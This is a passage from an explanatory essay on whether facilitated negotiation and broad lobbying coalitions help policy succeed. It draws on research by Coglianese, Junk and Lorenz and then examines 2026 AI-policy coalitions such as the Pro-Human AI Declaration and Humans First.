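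Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit" and think it matters more than saving time. Neither is disinterested, since Langbein helped run the survey and the EPA supported the research for the article. Coglianese, who saw a preliminary draft of the second phase, points out that about 85 per cent of the people who had negotiated said the benefits at least equalled the costs, but so did 76 per cent of those in conventional rulemaking, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. People apparently liked taking part in either process.

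Participants who have spent months on a negotiation may also persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein reply that 95 per cent of them named something they disliked, and that the psychological cause hardly matters if people accept the rule. This is reasonable for the participants, but the survey measures legitimacy by how acceptable a rule is to those who helped develop it, which excludes the tank truck companies. A union president may leave an AI negotiation satisfied while her members, who heard none of the discussion, think she gave away too much.

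The survey also suggests that much of the bargaining happens outside formal sessions. More than nine in ten participants said that results of informal talks were included in the rule. A few worried about how secret and exclusive those talks were. Facilitators can set fair rules for formal sessions, but they have less control over who takes part in informal talks.

### Can weaker groups hold their own?

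In the survey, 42 per cent of environmental representatives said it had been difficult to decide whether to take part, compared with 23 per cent of business representatives. Large businesses spent an average of 432,000 dollars on research and information, while state governments spent 2,260 dollars, but spending varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant. Environmental groups reported using about half of their available resources on a negotiation, compared with an average of 26 per cent for all participants. They were also more likely to say that their influence had been minor or non-existent (41 per cent, compared with 8 per cent of general business representatives).

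Freeman and Langbein point out that poorer groups were at a similar disadvantage in conventional rulemaking, and conclude that negotiation didn't make matters worse. But Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that although negotiated rulemaking appeared more responsive to participants than the conventional process, its outcomes may be more unequal.

Researchers who study other kinds of collaboration also see unequal power as a serious obstacle. In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), Chris Ansell and Alison Gash reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies made decisions jointly with outside groups. They identified three important starting conditions: the balance of power and resources, the participants' incentives to take part, and their history of conflict or cooperation. Good facilitators can then help people talk face to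 face, build trust and reach small early agreements that make larger ones easier. But Ansell and Gash argue that when some groups are too weak to take part properly, collaboration needs a deliberate effort to strengthen them. An AI coalition might, for example, pay for a parents' group to have its own technical adviser.

The review helps identify which conditions might matter, but it can't show how much each contributes, because the cases differ in subject and method.

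*The Role of Bridging Cultural Practices in Racially and Socioeconomically Diverse Civic Organizations* (2014), by Ruth Braunstein, Brad Fulton and Richard Wood, examines how mixed civic groups hold together. It combines fieldwork in one local organising coalition with a national survey of 178 such coalitions. Many member organisations were congregations, and the study focused on shared prayer. Certain ways of praying together reminded members of what they had in common, and the more diverse coalitions used them more. This is evidence that leaders of mixed groups feel a need for such practices. Because the survey covered only surviving coalitions, it can't show that the practices helped them survive. An alliance of churches, secular unions and AI researchers would also need a ritual other than prayer.

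### A go-between with influence

If facilitation can help a group, bad facilitation can presumably harm it. Paolo Spada and James Vreeland tested one danger in an experiment, *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), and found that moderators who departed from neutrality could shift participants' views. Because the researchers controlled what the moderators did, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, but it doesn't show that a neutral moderator produces a wiser decision.

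In *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously* (2012), Karin Ingold and Frédéric Varone used network analysis to find the brokers who stood between opposing camps in Swiss climate policy. They argue that brokers can help bring about a compromise while also pursuing their own interests. Switzerland has a long tradition of consensus politics, so brokers may have an easier job there than in the American Congress.

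Researchers have also begun to test AI systems as mediators. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a language model read the opinions of people in small British groups and draft a statement for each group. Participants criticised the draft and the system revised it, much as a facilitator does with the single-text procedure. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants spoke only for themselves and did not have to defend a compromise to a union executive or a board of trustees. A coalition would also want to know which company had trained the mediator, especially if the negotiations were about that company.

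### Easy cases and missing failures

It is difficult to show that facilitation causes good outcomes, because people don't hire facilitators at random. Advice on negotiated rulemaking told agencies to choose issues with a limited number of affected parties, a deadline, a reasonable chance of consensus and no need for anyone to compromise a fundamental value. Coglianese found that the EPA largely followed this advice. It never negotiated its broadest rules, such as the national air quality standards for ozone. He also found two rules that the agency had considered negotiating before it rejected or abandoned the idea, and opponents later sued over both.

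This selection should have made negotiated rules look better than ordinary ones. That strengthens Coglianese's finding, since the lawsuit rate was no lower even for these comparatively promising cases. But it weakens the survey's evidence, because if the EPA negotiated where people were already inclined to agree, some of their satisfaction would have existed without a facilitator. The researchers matched the two sets of rules on several visible features, but could not easily do so for the parties' willingness to make a deal.

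Failures are also underrepresented. Only six of the 101 people in the first phase of the survey came from the one negotiation that had failed. Kerwin and Langbein dropped the troubled farmworker negotiation because they struggled to find participants to interview. Outside government, a failed attempt may leave even less evidence. If a facilitator calls a bishop and a union president and both refuse to meet, the only record may be a few emails.

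Agencies could have produced better evidence by listing rules that seemed suitable for negotiation and randomly choosing which to negotiate. Coglianese noted that no agency had done this. Even that experiment would test the committee, the search for consensus and the facilitator together. To find out whether skill matters, researchers would also have to randomly assign experienced and inexperienced facilitators to similar disputes.

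### When an agreement becomes policy

In the late 1970s, environmental groups and industry met in the National Coal Policy Project and agreed on several hundred proposals. The project showed that opponents could agree, but most of the proposals never became law.

The Grand Canyon negotiations of 1991 had a more practical result. The EPA had proposed that a coal-fired power plant in Arizona cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over 30 days, to reduce haze in the national park. The cut would have cost the plant's owners an estimated two billion dollars, while environmentalists wanted a 90 per cent cut averaged over three hours. Neither side liked the proposal, so both had a reason to look for a better one. After two months of intense talks, they settled on a 90 per cent cut averaged over a full year.

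Several conditions favoured a deal. Few parties were involved, they could trade the size of the cut against the averaging period, and they knew roughly what to expect if the talks failed. The EPA also had the power to put their agreement into force. It had not promised to do so, but it adopted the recommendation, and President George H. W. Bush celebrated the rule with a ceremony at the canyon. Five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant had not taken part in the talks, and they sued because they feared higher energy costs. About a year and a half later, the court upheld the rule.

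## Do broad coalitions win more often?

The Grand Canyon negotiators had an agency ready to adopt their deal. Most coalitions first have to get the attention of legislators or officials, and political scientists have tried to measure whether unlikely allies help. They seem to help a bill get through committee, and they help on issues where many lobbyists are active. On issues with fewer lobbyists, diverse coalitions have done worse than uniform ones. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and the studies define winning differently. A coalition can win by getting a measure onto the agenda, or by blocking, amending or passing it, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

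### Why most campaigns for change fail

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

The status quo has an advantage partly because a bill has to survive committee, pass both chambers and get the president's signature, while its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill had a 70 per cent chance of clearing each of these four steps, and the steps were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 24 per cent.

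Money may still matter despite its weak link to outcomes. Wealthy groups are often on both sides of an issue, so their spending may cancel out. Existing policy also reflects earlier wins by well-funded groups, which may now only need to defend it. Hojnacki, Leech and Summary (2011) suggest that inequality enters when groups decide which issues to lobby on, since corporations, trade associations and professional associations dominate the lobbying community. A sample of issues that already have lobbyists leaves out problems that nobody paid to raise.

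*Hijacking the Agenda*, by Witko, Morgan and colleagues, studies that earlier stage using more than 20 years of floor speeches by several hundred members of Congress. It argues that Congress puts the economic concerns of business and the wealthy ahead of those of other Americans, and examines the part campaign contributions play. Money could therefore influence what Congress discusses even if it poorly predicts who wins afterwards. The 98 issues also predate super PACs, so they are weak evidence about what the AI industry's election spending can achieve.

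Opponents have an advantage in state legislatures too. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, cite research by Butler and Miller on more than 26,000 bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Bills were less likely to get through committee when at least half of the lobbyists opposed them, even if other lobbyists were in favour. Most of the research on coalition diversity concerns a measure's supporters, so it is less clear whether a blocking coalition benefits from being broad.

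### Getting past the committee chair

Most bills die in committee, often because the chair never takes them up. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He counted a bill as successful if a committee held a markup (a meeting to consider amendments) or sent the bill to the full chamber.

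Lorenz distinguished the size of a coalition from the variety of interests in it. A coalition of three drug companies is the same size as one made up of a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group, but it is less diverse. Committees were more likely to take up bills with diverse supporters. Other things being equal, large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones. Campaign contributions had no detectable association with whether committees took up a bill. Diversity mattered more when the two parties shared control of the government, presumably because a bill then had to satisfy a wider range of people.

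His data came from MapLight, a non-profit that recorded organisations' public positions, mostly on bills that were advancing or in the news. About 21 per cent of the bills with recorded positions got out of committee, compared with about 7 per cent of all bills, so the sample is weak evidence about bills that nobody noticed. Some of the "coalitions" were also just organisations that happened to agree on a bill and may never have spoken to each other.

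The effect of a coalition's diversity is also hard to separate from the effect of the bill's content, because a sponsor usually attracts new allies by changing the bill. For example, Representative Fred Upton wanted changes to drug approval that the pharmaceutical industry favoured and consumer groups opposed. The final bill, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, combined these changes with money for medical research and opioid treatment. It won the support of university medical centres and patient groups, and passed by large majorities. The broad support may have persuaded legislators, but they may also have voted for the bill because they wanted the funding.

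Cohen and colleagues give a clearer idea of the size of the association, using 1,914 bills on sectors affected by climate change in California's lower house from 2001 to 2020. About 60 per cent of the bills got through committee, and very few of those failed before the floor vote. Organisations can send the committee a letter stating their position, and the staff list the senders in a public analysis of the bill. Writing a letter costs far less than hiring a lobbyist.

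To measure the breadth of support, Cohen and colleagues sorted the letter writers by subject and type of organisation, for example environmental citizen groups or agricultural businesses. They then calculated an "effective number" of types:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Each p is one type's share of the supporters. If six of ten letters come from one type and four other types send one each, the squared shares add up to 0.40, and N is 2.5 rather than 5. The diversity index combines this with S, the number of supporters who aren't major lobbyists:

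Diversity = √(S + 1) × ln(N + 1)

A bill to exempt small poultry farmers from inspections had 23 such supporters and an effective number of 3.2, which gives a score of about 7. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance of passing committee rose from about 52 per cent at a score of 0 to about 84 per cent at a score of 7. The increase was larger, from 42 to 86 per cent, when no major lobbyist wrote in support. When ten or more major lobbyists wrote in support, the diversity of the other letter writers made no detectable difference.

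These figures exaggerate what diversity alone might do. A score of 0 means that nobody in the sample wrote in support, so the figures compare bills that had broad support with bills that had none. The index also rises with the number of supporters. A bill on energy efficiency for poorer households scored about 7 as well, with 51 supporters but an effective number of only 1.6. In a separate test that controlled for the number of letters, diversity was even more strongly associated with passage, but the lowest score still meant no support at all.

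California bills that drew no lobbying got through committee more than 80 per cent of the time, while those with 50 or more recorded instances of lobbying had almost no chance. But the state's lobbying records don't include lobbyists' positions, and controversial bills attract lobbyists on both sides. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a safety group's bill would do better without a lobbyist.

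### Changing the text

Groups that can't pass or stop a measure may still change its wording. Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied lobbying on federal agency rules and found that coalitions had influence when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. Earlier studies had found no relationship between coalition lobbying and success, or a negative one. Agency staff have to defend a rule's details, so technical information may sway them more than it would a legislator worried about re-election.

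Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews rules. Across more than 1,500 regulations, they found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. They expected lobbying to matter most when groups agreed. As with the committee studies, officials may have wanted to make some of these changes anyway.

The kind of diversity matters too. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments co-signed by organisations on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with different types of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. An alliance between a left-wing and a right-wing advocacy group may therefore attract press coverage without having much influence on an agency. A nurses'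 union and an engineering society could have more influence together, even if all their members voted the same way.

Coalitions don't benefit all their members equally. In her dissertation, *Power to the partner*, Dwidar found that working in coalitions significantly increased the influence of mainstream groups, but not of organisations representing minorities. Minority advocates did gain influence when their coalitions had more elite partners. This gives a small civil-rights group a reason to work with a well-connected AI safety organisation, but doing so leaves it dependent on that partner. In later research on 1,700 coalitions working for social, racial and economic justice, Dwidar found systematic success among those whose members had different backgrounds and specialties, and whose structure helped members learn from one another and adapt.

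In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney studied advocates for poor people in the years before the 1996 welfare reform. She argues that these groups, which had little money of their own, compensated by working with different kinds of partner. Her analysis includes which proposals made it into the legislation. Many anti-poverty groups opposed the final law, so a coalition could win provisions in the bill and still lose the main fight. The evidence comes from one policy area and one unusually important reform, so it is more useful for understanding how such alliances work than for judging how often they succeed.

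### When does diversity stop helping?

The best test of whether diversity helps a working coalition is *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019), which studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It included only groups that were actively lobbying together, while some studies count everyone on the same side of an issue. It counted a coalition as successful if it got the policy it wanted, whether that meant changing a policy or keeping it.

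On issues that drew a lot of lobbying, more diverse coalitions had significantly more success than less diverse ones. On issues that drew little lobbying, the relationship was reversed. Junk's explanation is that diverse coalitions are harder to run and put their members' reputations at risk. When lobbying is heavy, policymakers worry about the political consequences of a decision without broad support, and the coalition's members have a stronger reason to overcome their differences. When lobbying is light, the coalition still has these problems but gets less in return.

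The study measures attention from lobbyists rather than the public. An obscure clause on AI audits might attract dozens of corporate lobbyists while most voters have never heard of it, and Junk's findings would then favour a diverse coalition. A technical standard that only three companies care about might call for a small group of specialists instead. The study covers only 50 issues, too few to show exactly how much lobbyist attention it takes for diverse coalitions to gain the advantage, and the result may not apply to Congress.

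Even when broad support helps a bill, it may not decide whether the bill passes. In 2019, California limited when police may use deadly force through AB 392, which had the backing of more than 200 organisations, including clergy, unions and businesses. The next year SB 731, a bill to let the state remove officers from the profession for serious misconduct, failed with 66 organisations behind it. AB 392's larger coalition may explain the difference, but its author had also softened the bill, and major police groups then dropped their opposition. That compromise may have mattered more than the coalition, though the coalition may have helped to force it.

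### Two ways an unlikely ally might help

Researchers propose two main mechanisms, the first of which is signalling. Legislators can't study every bill, so they use a bill's supporters as a clue to whether it is safe to support. Support from an unlikely ally is more informative than support from a usual one because it is harder to get.

In an invented example, a legislator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that voting for an AI audit bill would be politically safe, meaning it wouldn't lose her votes at home. A safety group endorses 90 per cent of safe bills like this, but also 80 per cent of risky ones, so its endorsement raises her estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent. A truck drivers' union endorses 30 per cent of the safe bills and 5 per cent of the risky ones, so its endorsement would raise her estimate from 50 to 86 per cent.

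The union's support becomes less informative if it starts signing whatever its allies send. If it endorses 60 per cent of the safe bills and 50 per cent of the risky ones, its support raises her estimate to just 55 per cent. Party loyalty can have a similar effect. In an interview, *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson reports that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to support their side's coalition. A legislator then learns little from a long list of groups that all side with one party. Support from across the party divide might be more informative because it has become rarer, but Dwidar's finding on bipartisan coalitions is a reason not to assume so.

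Signalling should also fail when the legislator doesn't need the clue. In *Signal Rockets in a Crowd*, Junk argues that such signals are most useful to policymakers when many advocates compete and their preferences are hard to judge. On a quiet issue, there may be little political danger to warn about. A legislator who already knows how the voters in her district feel won't learn much from a coalition.

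Second, Lorenz points out that a diverse coalition can connect a bill to the local interests of many legislators. The doctors' association may get a meeting with one committee member, and the insurer with another whose district includes its headquarters, while three drug companies might all get meetings with the same person. When a coalition reaches several legislators, the chair can see that the bill has a chance beyond the committee and has a better reason to spend time on it.

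Reach requires the partners to do some work. If a church body and a union sign a statement but never call their legislators, their different contacts are wasted. Signalling needs less coordination. In California, committee staff put all of a bill's supporters on one public list, so legislators can see who supports it even if the supporters have never met. A coalition too loose to lobby together could still send a useful signal if someone collects the names. Neither mechanism helps much if party leaders have already decided how their members will vote.

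### Backing a likely winner

The main difficulty with all these studies is selection. Groups may join a coalition because its cause already looks likely to win. Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with partners from both parties if they see bipartisanship as a sign of likely success. A coalition could therefore be broad and active because its prospects were already good.

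If broad coalitions tend to form behind bills that are already likely to pass, they could win much more often without changing a single vote. Suppose a legislature considers 50 easy bills, of which 80 per cent pass, and 50 hard ones, of which 20 per cent pass. Broad coalitions form behind 40 of the easy bills and 10 of the hard ones. Of the 50 bills with broad coalitions, 34 will pass, or 68 per cent. Of the other 50, 16 will pass, or 32 per cent. Researchers can control for a sponsor's party or seniority, but they can't fully observe how easy a bill was to pass.

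Selection can also make broad coalitions look less useful than they are. Hojnacki's 1997 study found that groups have more reason to seek allies when they face strong organised opposition. If broad coalitions therefore form mainly around hard bills, a simple comparison will understate their effect. Both kinds of selection probably occur, and their balance may differ between a popular child-safety bill and one that most of the AI industry opposes.

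Experiments can avoid the problem, because the researcher decides which coalition supports which proposal. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes one in which Washington congressional staff took part in simulated lobbying on health policy, to test whether they judge a coalition by its credibility instead of examining its claims. A simulation can isolate the effect of credibility, but staff members who choose a proposal in one don't risk angering a donor. A field experiment could come closer to real conditions by randomly varying which of a bill's actual supporters contacts each legislator's office and recording which offices agree to a meeting.

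## What happened when AI safety groups convened the left, the right, unions and churches?

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, gathered about 90 people from the left, the right, unions and churches in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. They agreed quickly, and the institute published the principles in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Agreeing on particular laws has been much harder. Another group, Humans First, tried to bring progressives and conservatives into one organisation and gave up after a few months.

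### Signatures before the meeting

The institute had been recruiting prominent supporters for years. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the 23 principles for AI research that it drew up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, as Nguyen (2026) recalls in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. Its 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn. Musk signed the letter before founding an AI company.

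In October 2025, the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses human abilities until the public supports it and scientists can ensure it is controllable. More than 850 public figures signed, according to *US group rallies media, tech figures in call to check artificial superintelligence* (2025), which cites Reuters. The early signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

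All four also signed the 2026 declaration, so the New Orleans meeting can't explain their willingness to appear together. The main change was the number of organisations. More than 40 backed the declaration at its release, according to *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Unlike a broadcaster, who risks only his own reputation by signing, a union president has to justify the decision to her members. By November 2026, the declaration's website showed 908 individual signers and 313 organisations.

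### Ninety people in a hotel

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, invited the participants. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, told Nguyen that she and her colleagues had talked with Tegmark a great deal over the preceding months. She couldn't go to New Orleans but helped draft the declaration. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, had already attended a trial meeting in Manhattan. The institute's press release, Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), says the text was written at several workshops and ratified at the New Orleans gathering.

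The participants didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, and Nguyen reported in March that the guest list was still private. Because of this secrecy, nobody could refuse to attend because of another guest, and allies couldn't pressure anyone to stay away on those grounds. The guests also couldn't ask their members beforehand about sitting down with those particular people.

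Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the Future of Life Institute's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26 to 28 January. Ekō's petition page, also called *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates the text to 28 January. The later dates are more likely to be right because the organisers published them.

Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed, for example that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Every position in the declaration had the approval of at least 94 per cent of those attending, so if all 90 voted, no more than five people rejected any one position. But the figure covers only the positions that reached the declaration. If the organisers had dropped every position with less than 90 per cent approval, the rest would show near-consensus however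 much the group had argued about the ones dropped.

Allen also said there was agreement that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. The published text has a narrower rule, which bars developers from designing systems that can control weapons of mass destruction. A general principle on human control might cover a drone that chooses its own targets, but the signers could easily disagree about whether it does.

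The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this a "very deliberate design choice". At earlier conferences, she had seen companies dominate discussions because of their size and money. A similar concern could apply to the institute, which has more than 35 full-time staff and was hosting church and parents' groups with far smaller budgets. The participants who spoke to Nguyen didn't complain about this, though people who felt pressured may have been less willing to talk to a reporter.

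Excluding the industry made agreement easier, but it also meant nobody at the meeting had to answer the strongest objections to the text. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, who attended, told Nguyen he couldn't foresee political opposition from the left or the right. Dawn noted that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismissed the institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and help China. The ban applied only to the meeting, and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who went on to run Microsoft AI, later signed the text.

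### The draft and the final text

The draft on the event page is nearly identical to the published declaration, and the preamble, which the institute wrote, is the same word for word. The draft has 34 entries because a principle on honesty about what AI systems can do appears twice, under human control and under corporate accountability. The final version lists it once, for a total of 33, which probably explains why Dawn reported 34 principles and Hardin reported 33. The institute may have updated the event page after the meeting, so the participants may have changed an earlier version.

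A more important difference is that, in the draft, the signatories agree with "the spirit of the following principles". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as published, omits that sentence, so its signers appear to endorse each principle as written. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was more cautious, publishing a supplement that supports the spirit of the principles and then lists its own demands, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of these three is among the 33 principles.

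The Tech Institute is a separate entity from the AFL-CIO. The Verge first reported, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and later published a correction. The error made support for the text look much broader than it was, because the AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions.

The institute had invested in staff who could build ties with union boards and congregations, including a labour outreach specialist and a moral theologian who acted as its liaison to American religious groups. The organisers also included several people from Worldview Studio, among them a director of design and an event manager.

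But the institute had its own stake in the outcome. It chose the guests, wrote the preamble and published the result, and it had campaigned for limits on superintelligence well before the meeting. Its main demand from 2025 appears almost unchanged as the declaration's third principle. The other participants may have sincerely agreed with it, and they also got principles on family bonds, religious liberty and shared prosperity. The format made this easy because a list of principles can include something for everyone, while a legislator has to decide which bill to push first.

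### Asking the voters afterwards

In February 2026, the institute had Tavern Research poll voters on the principles. The declaration's website describes a sample of 1,004 likely voters from web panels, weighted by age, race, education and other characteristics. Eighty per cent preferred keeping humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI, and 10 per cent weren't sure. Seventy-three per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe.

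Nguyen gives 80 per cent as the highest level of support for any principle, while Hardin gives 83 per cent for the statement that humanity must remain in control of AI. They may be describing different questions, such as one on a broad theme and one on a single principle. The difference matters little, because the margin of error for a sample of this size is about three points either way.

Javorsky said the poll showed that the principles appealed to ordinary people as well as to the activists in the room. It does show support in both parties. But few people would say that companies should be allowed to exploit children, and the question about strong oversight versus lightly regulated AI left out the possible drawbacks of oversight. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for instance, says that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. A poll that included this argument and a reply to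 it would better test whether support could survive a campaign. The superintelligence result is the most informative of these, because a ban would stop something that companies openly want to build.

If Ekō's date of 28 January is right, the poll also came too late for voters to influence the declaration's text, so it could only test the message.

### What the principles leave open

Some of the principles are almost specific enough to become law. For example, companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and test whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts in users before releasing them. Other principles leave most of the decisions to whoever writes the bill.

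| Principle | What the signers endorsed | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence race | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | What counts as superintelligence, who judges the consensus, how to measure buy-in |
| Independent oversight | Review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Which agency does it, and whether it is federal or state |
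| Child protection | No exploiting children through emotional attachment | Whether to ban companion chatbots for minors, and how companies check ages |
| Shared prosperity | Broad sharing of the benefits of AI | Taxes, wages, public ownership or something else |
| Personal liability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or prohibited products aimed at children | Which products to prohibit, and what the executive must have known |

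The declaration's principles can also conflict. It calls for protecting children, privacy and freedom of speech, but it doesn't settle whether an adult should have to show an ID to use a chatbot. The family groups and privacy advocates who disagree about age checks could therefore both sign it without changing their positions. The declaration also doesn't mention federal preemption.

This is one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, of the vague kind that Stix and Maas warned against. Weingarten would reply that the declaration was only meant as a beginning. She told Nguyen that her union could raise child safety alone, but lawmakers would become nervous if other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party joined in. "And you start with a statement of principles," she said. Her argument depends on the signers then asking lawmakers for the same thing.

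### Humans First

Humans First required its partners to do far more than sign their names. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March 2026, dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall to show that concern about AI crossed party lines. Joe Allen represented the MAGA right, and one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump.

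Exactly a month later, Humans First announced that it would become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" working for an America First AI policy. Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. The progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was a great idea in theory but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work". She said the left and right have different vocabularies and work in completely different ways. This fits the research finding that groups in frequent contact need more in common than groups that cooperate now and then. In New Orleans, people had to get along for a few days and could then go home to their own organisations, whereas Humans First had to choose slogans, allies and replies to each day's news under one name.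 The two sides also disagreed on policies such as age checks.

But Kremer isn't an ideal source, because she took over when the bipartisan version ended. Outside pressure is another possible explanation. About a month before the announcement, The Dossier, a right-wing newsletter published by Jordan Schachtel, had accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruists, and it later treated the rebrand as a confession. The exposé and the split came too close together for their timing to show which explanation is right.

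### Was it astroturf?

An astroturf campaign looks like a grassroots one, but an undisclosed sponsor organises and pays for it. The claim that the Center for AI Safety organised Humans First is well supported. In a later article, The Dossier wrote that NBC News had acknowledged that the center's staff founded the group, and the Washington Examiner also traced it to the center. In July, The Dossier's *Astroturf operations targeting the American right* featured a Capital Research Center researcher who said the group's articles of incorporation also linked it to the Center for AI Safety.

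The evidence about money is weaker. The Dossier reported that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. That total covers the whole center, so it doesn't show how much, if any, paid for Humans First. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that Humans First had become independent before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said, adding that she was raising funds herself. Her answer doesn't establish who paid for the group's first few months.

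A safety organisation can start a campaign and attract genuine supporters without deceiving anyone, as long as it tells them who started it. The people in the church hall were presumably worried about AI regardless of who had organised the meeting. But if nobody told them that the center's staff had set up the group, they had reason to feel misled, even though incorporation records are public, because few people check them before going to a meeting.

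The people who spread the charge had interests too. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post with more than 21 million views, by The Dossier's count. Musk, who owns an AI company, called the newsletter's findings "troubling". The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, calculated that the effective altruism movement had spent 5.9 billion dollars in six years, but its total includes general grant-making and left-of-centre causes. Kremer said her critics were the ones taking money from big AI companies.

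The dispute has since grown well beyond Humans First. By November, Sacks was calling organisations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people sometimes genuinely misunderstand the movement's ideas and that it could explain them better. Better explanations may help the movement's reputation, but a pastor deciding whether to join a coalition would probably find a list of its donors more useful.

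The same problem has come up again on the left. Irreplaceable, a campaign to pause AI and put it under public control, began on 28 August with Ornstein as a strategist. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the campaign offered organisers 2,000 dollars a week to help run walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Irreplaceable also came out of the Center for AI Safety, according to an announcement Protos cites. Its public pages don't name its donors. It may be the progressive organisation that Humans First promised, but Protos doesn't say that it is.

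### A conservative letter with a specific demand

On 18 May, the conservative group Humans First published a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, a more specific request than the declaration had made. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the letter compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls. More than 60 Trump supporters signed, including Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies also signed.

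Kremer had said she became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults commit crimes. The dangers The Decoder lists from the letter are mostly cyberattacks, bioweapons and threats to infrastructure, elections and the military, which are closer to safety advocates' traditional concerns. Schachtel would presumably see this as proof that the group had changed only how it presented itself. But Bannon had signed the 2025 superintelligence statement before Humans First existed, so some people on the right evidently held these views already.

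The letter is also some evidence for Leicht's argument that safety advocates need organisations with a clear party allegiance, because a conservative group could appeal to Trump in language that would have embarrassed its former progressive colleagues. The appeal doesn't seem to have moved him much. In September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

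### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for nearly 300 people. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed speakers including Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and several labour leaders. Steve Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), the two men agreed that tech leaders had too much power but showed little sign of agreeing on regulation.

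Sanders hoped Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A government could try both, as the United States did when it signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting trade. But each man would have to accept something his supporters dislike, and neither offered to.

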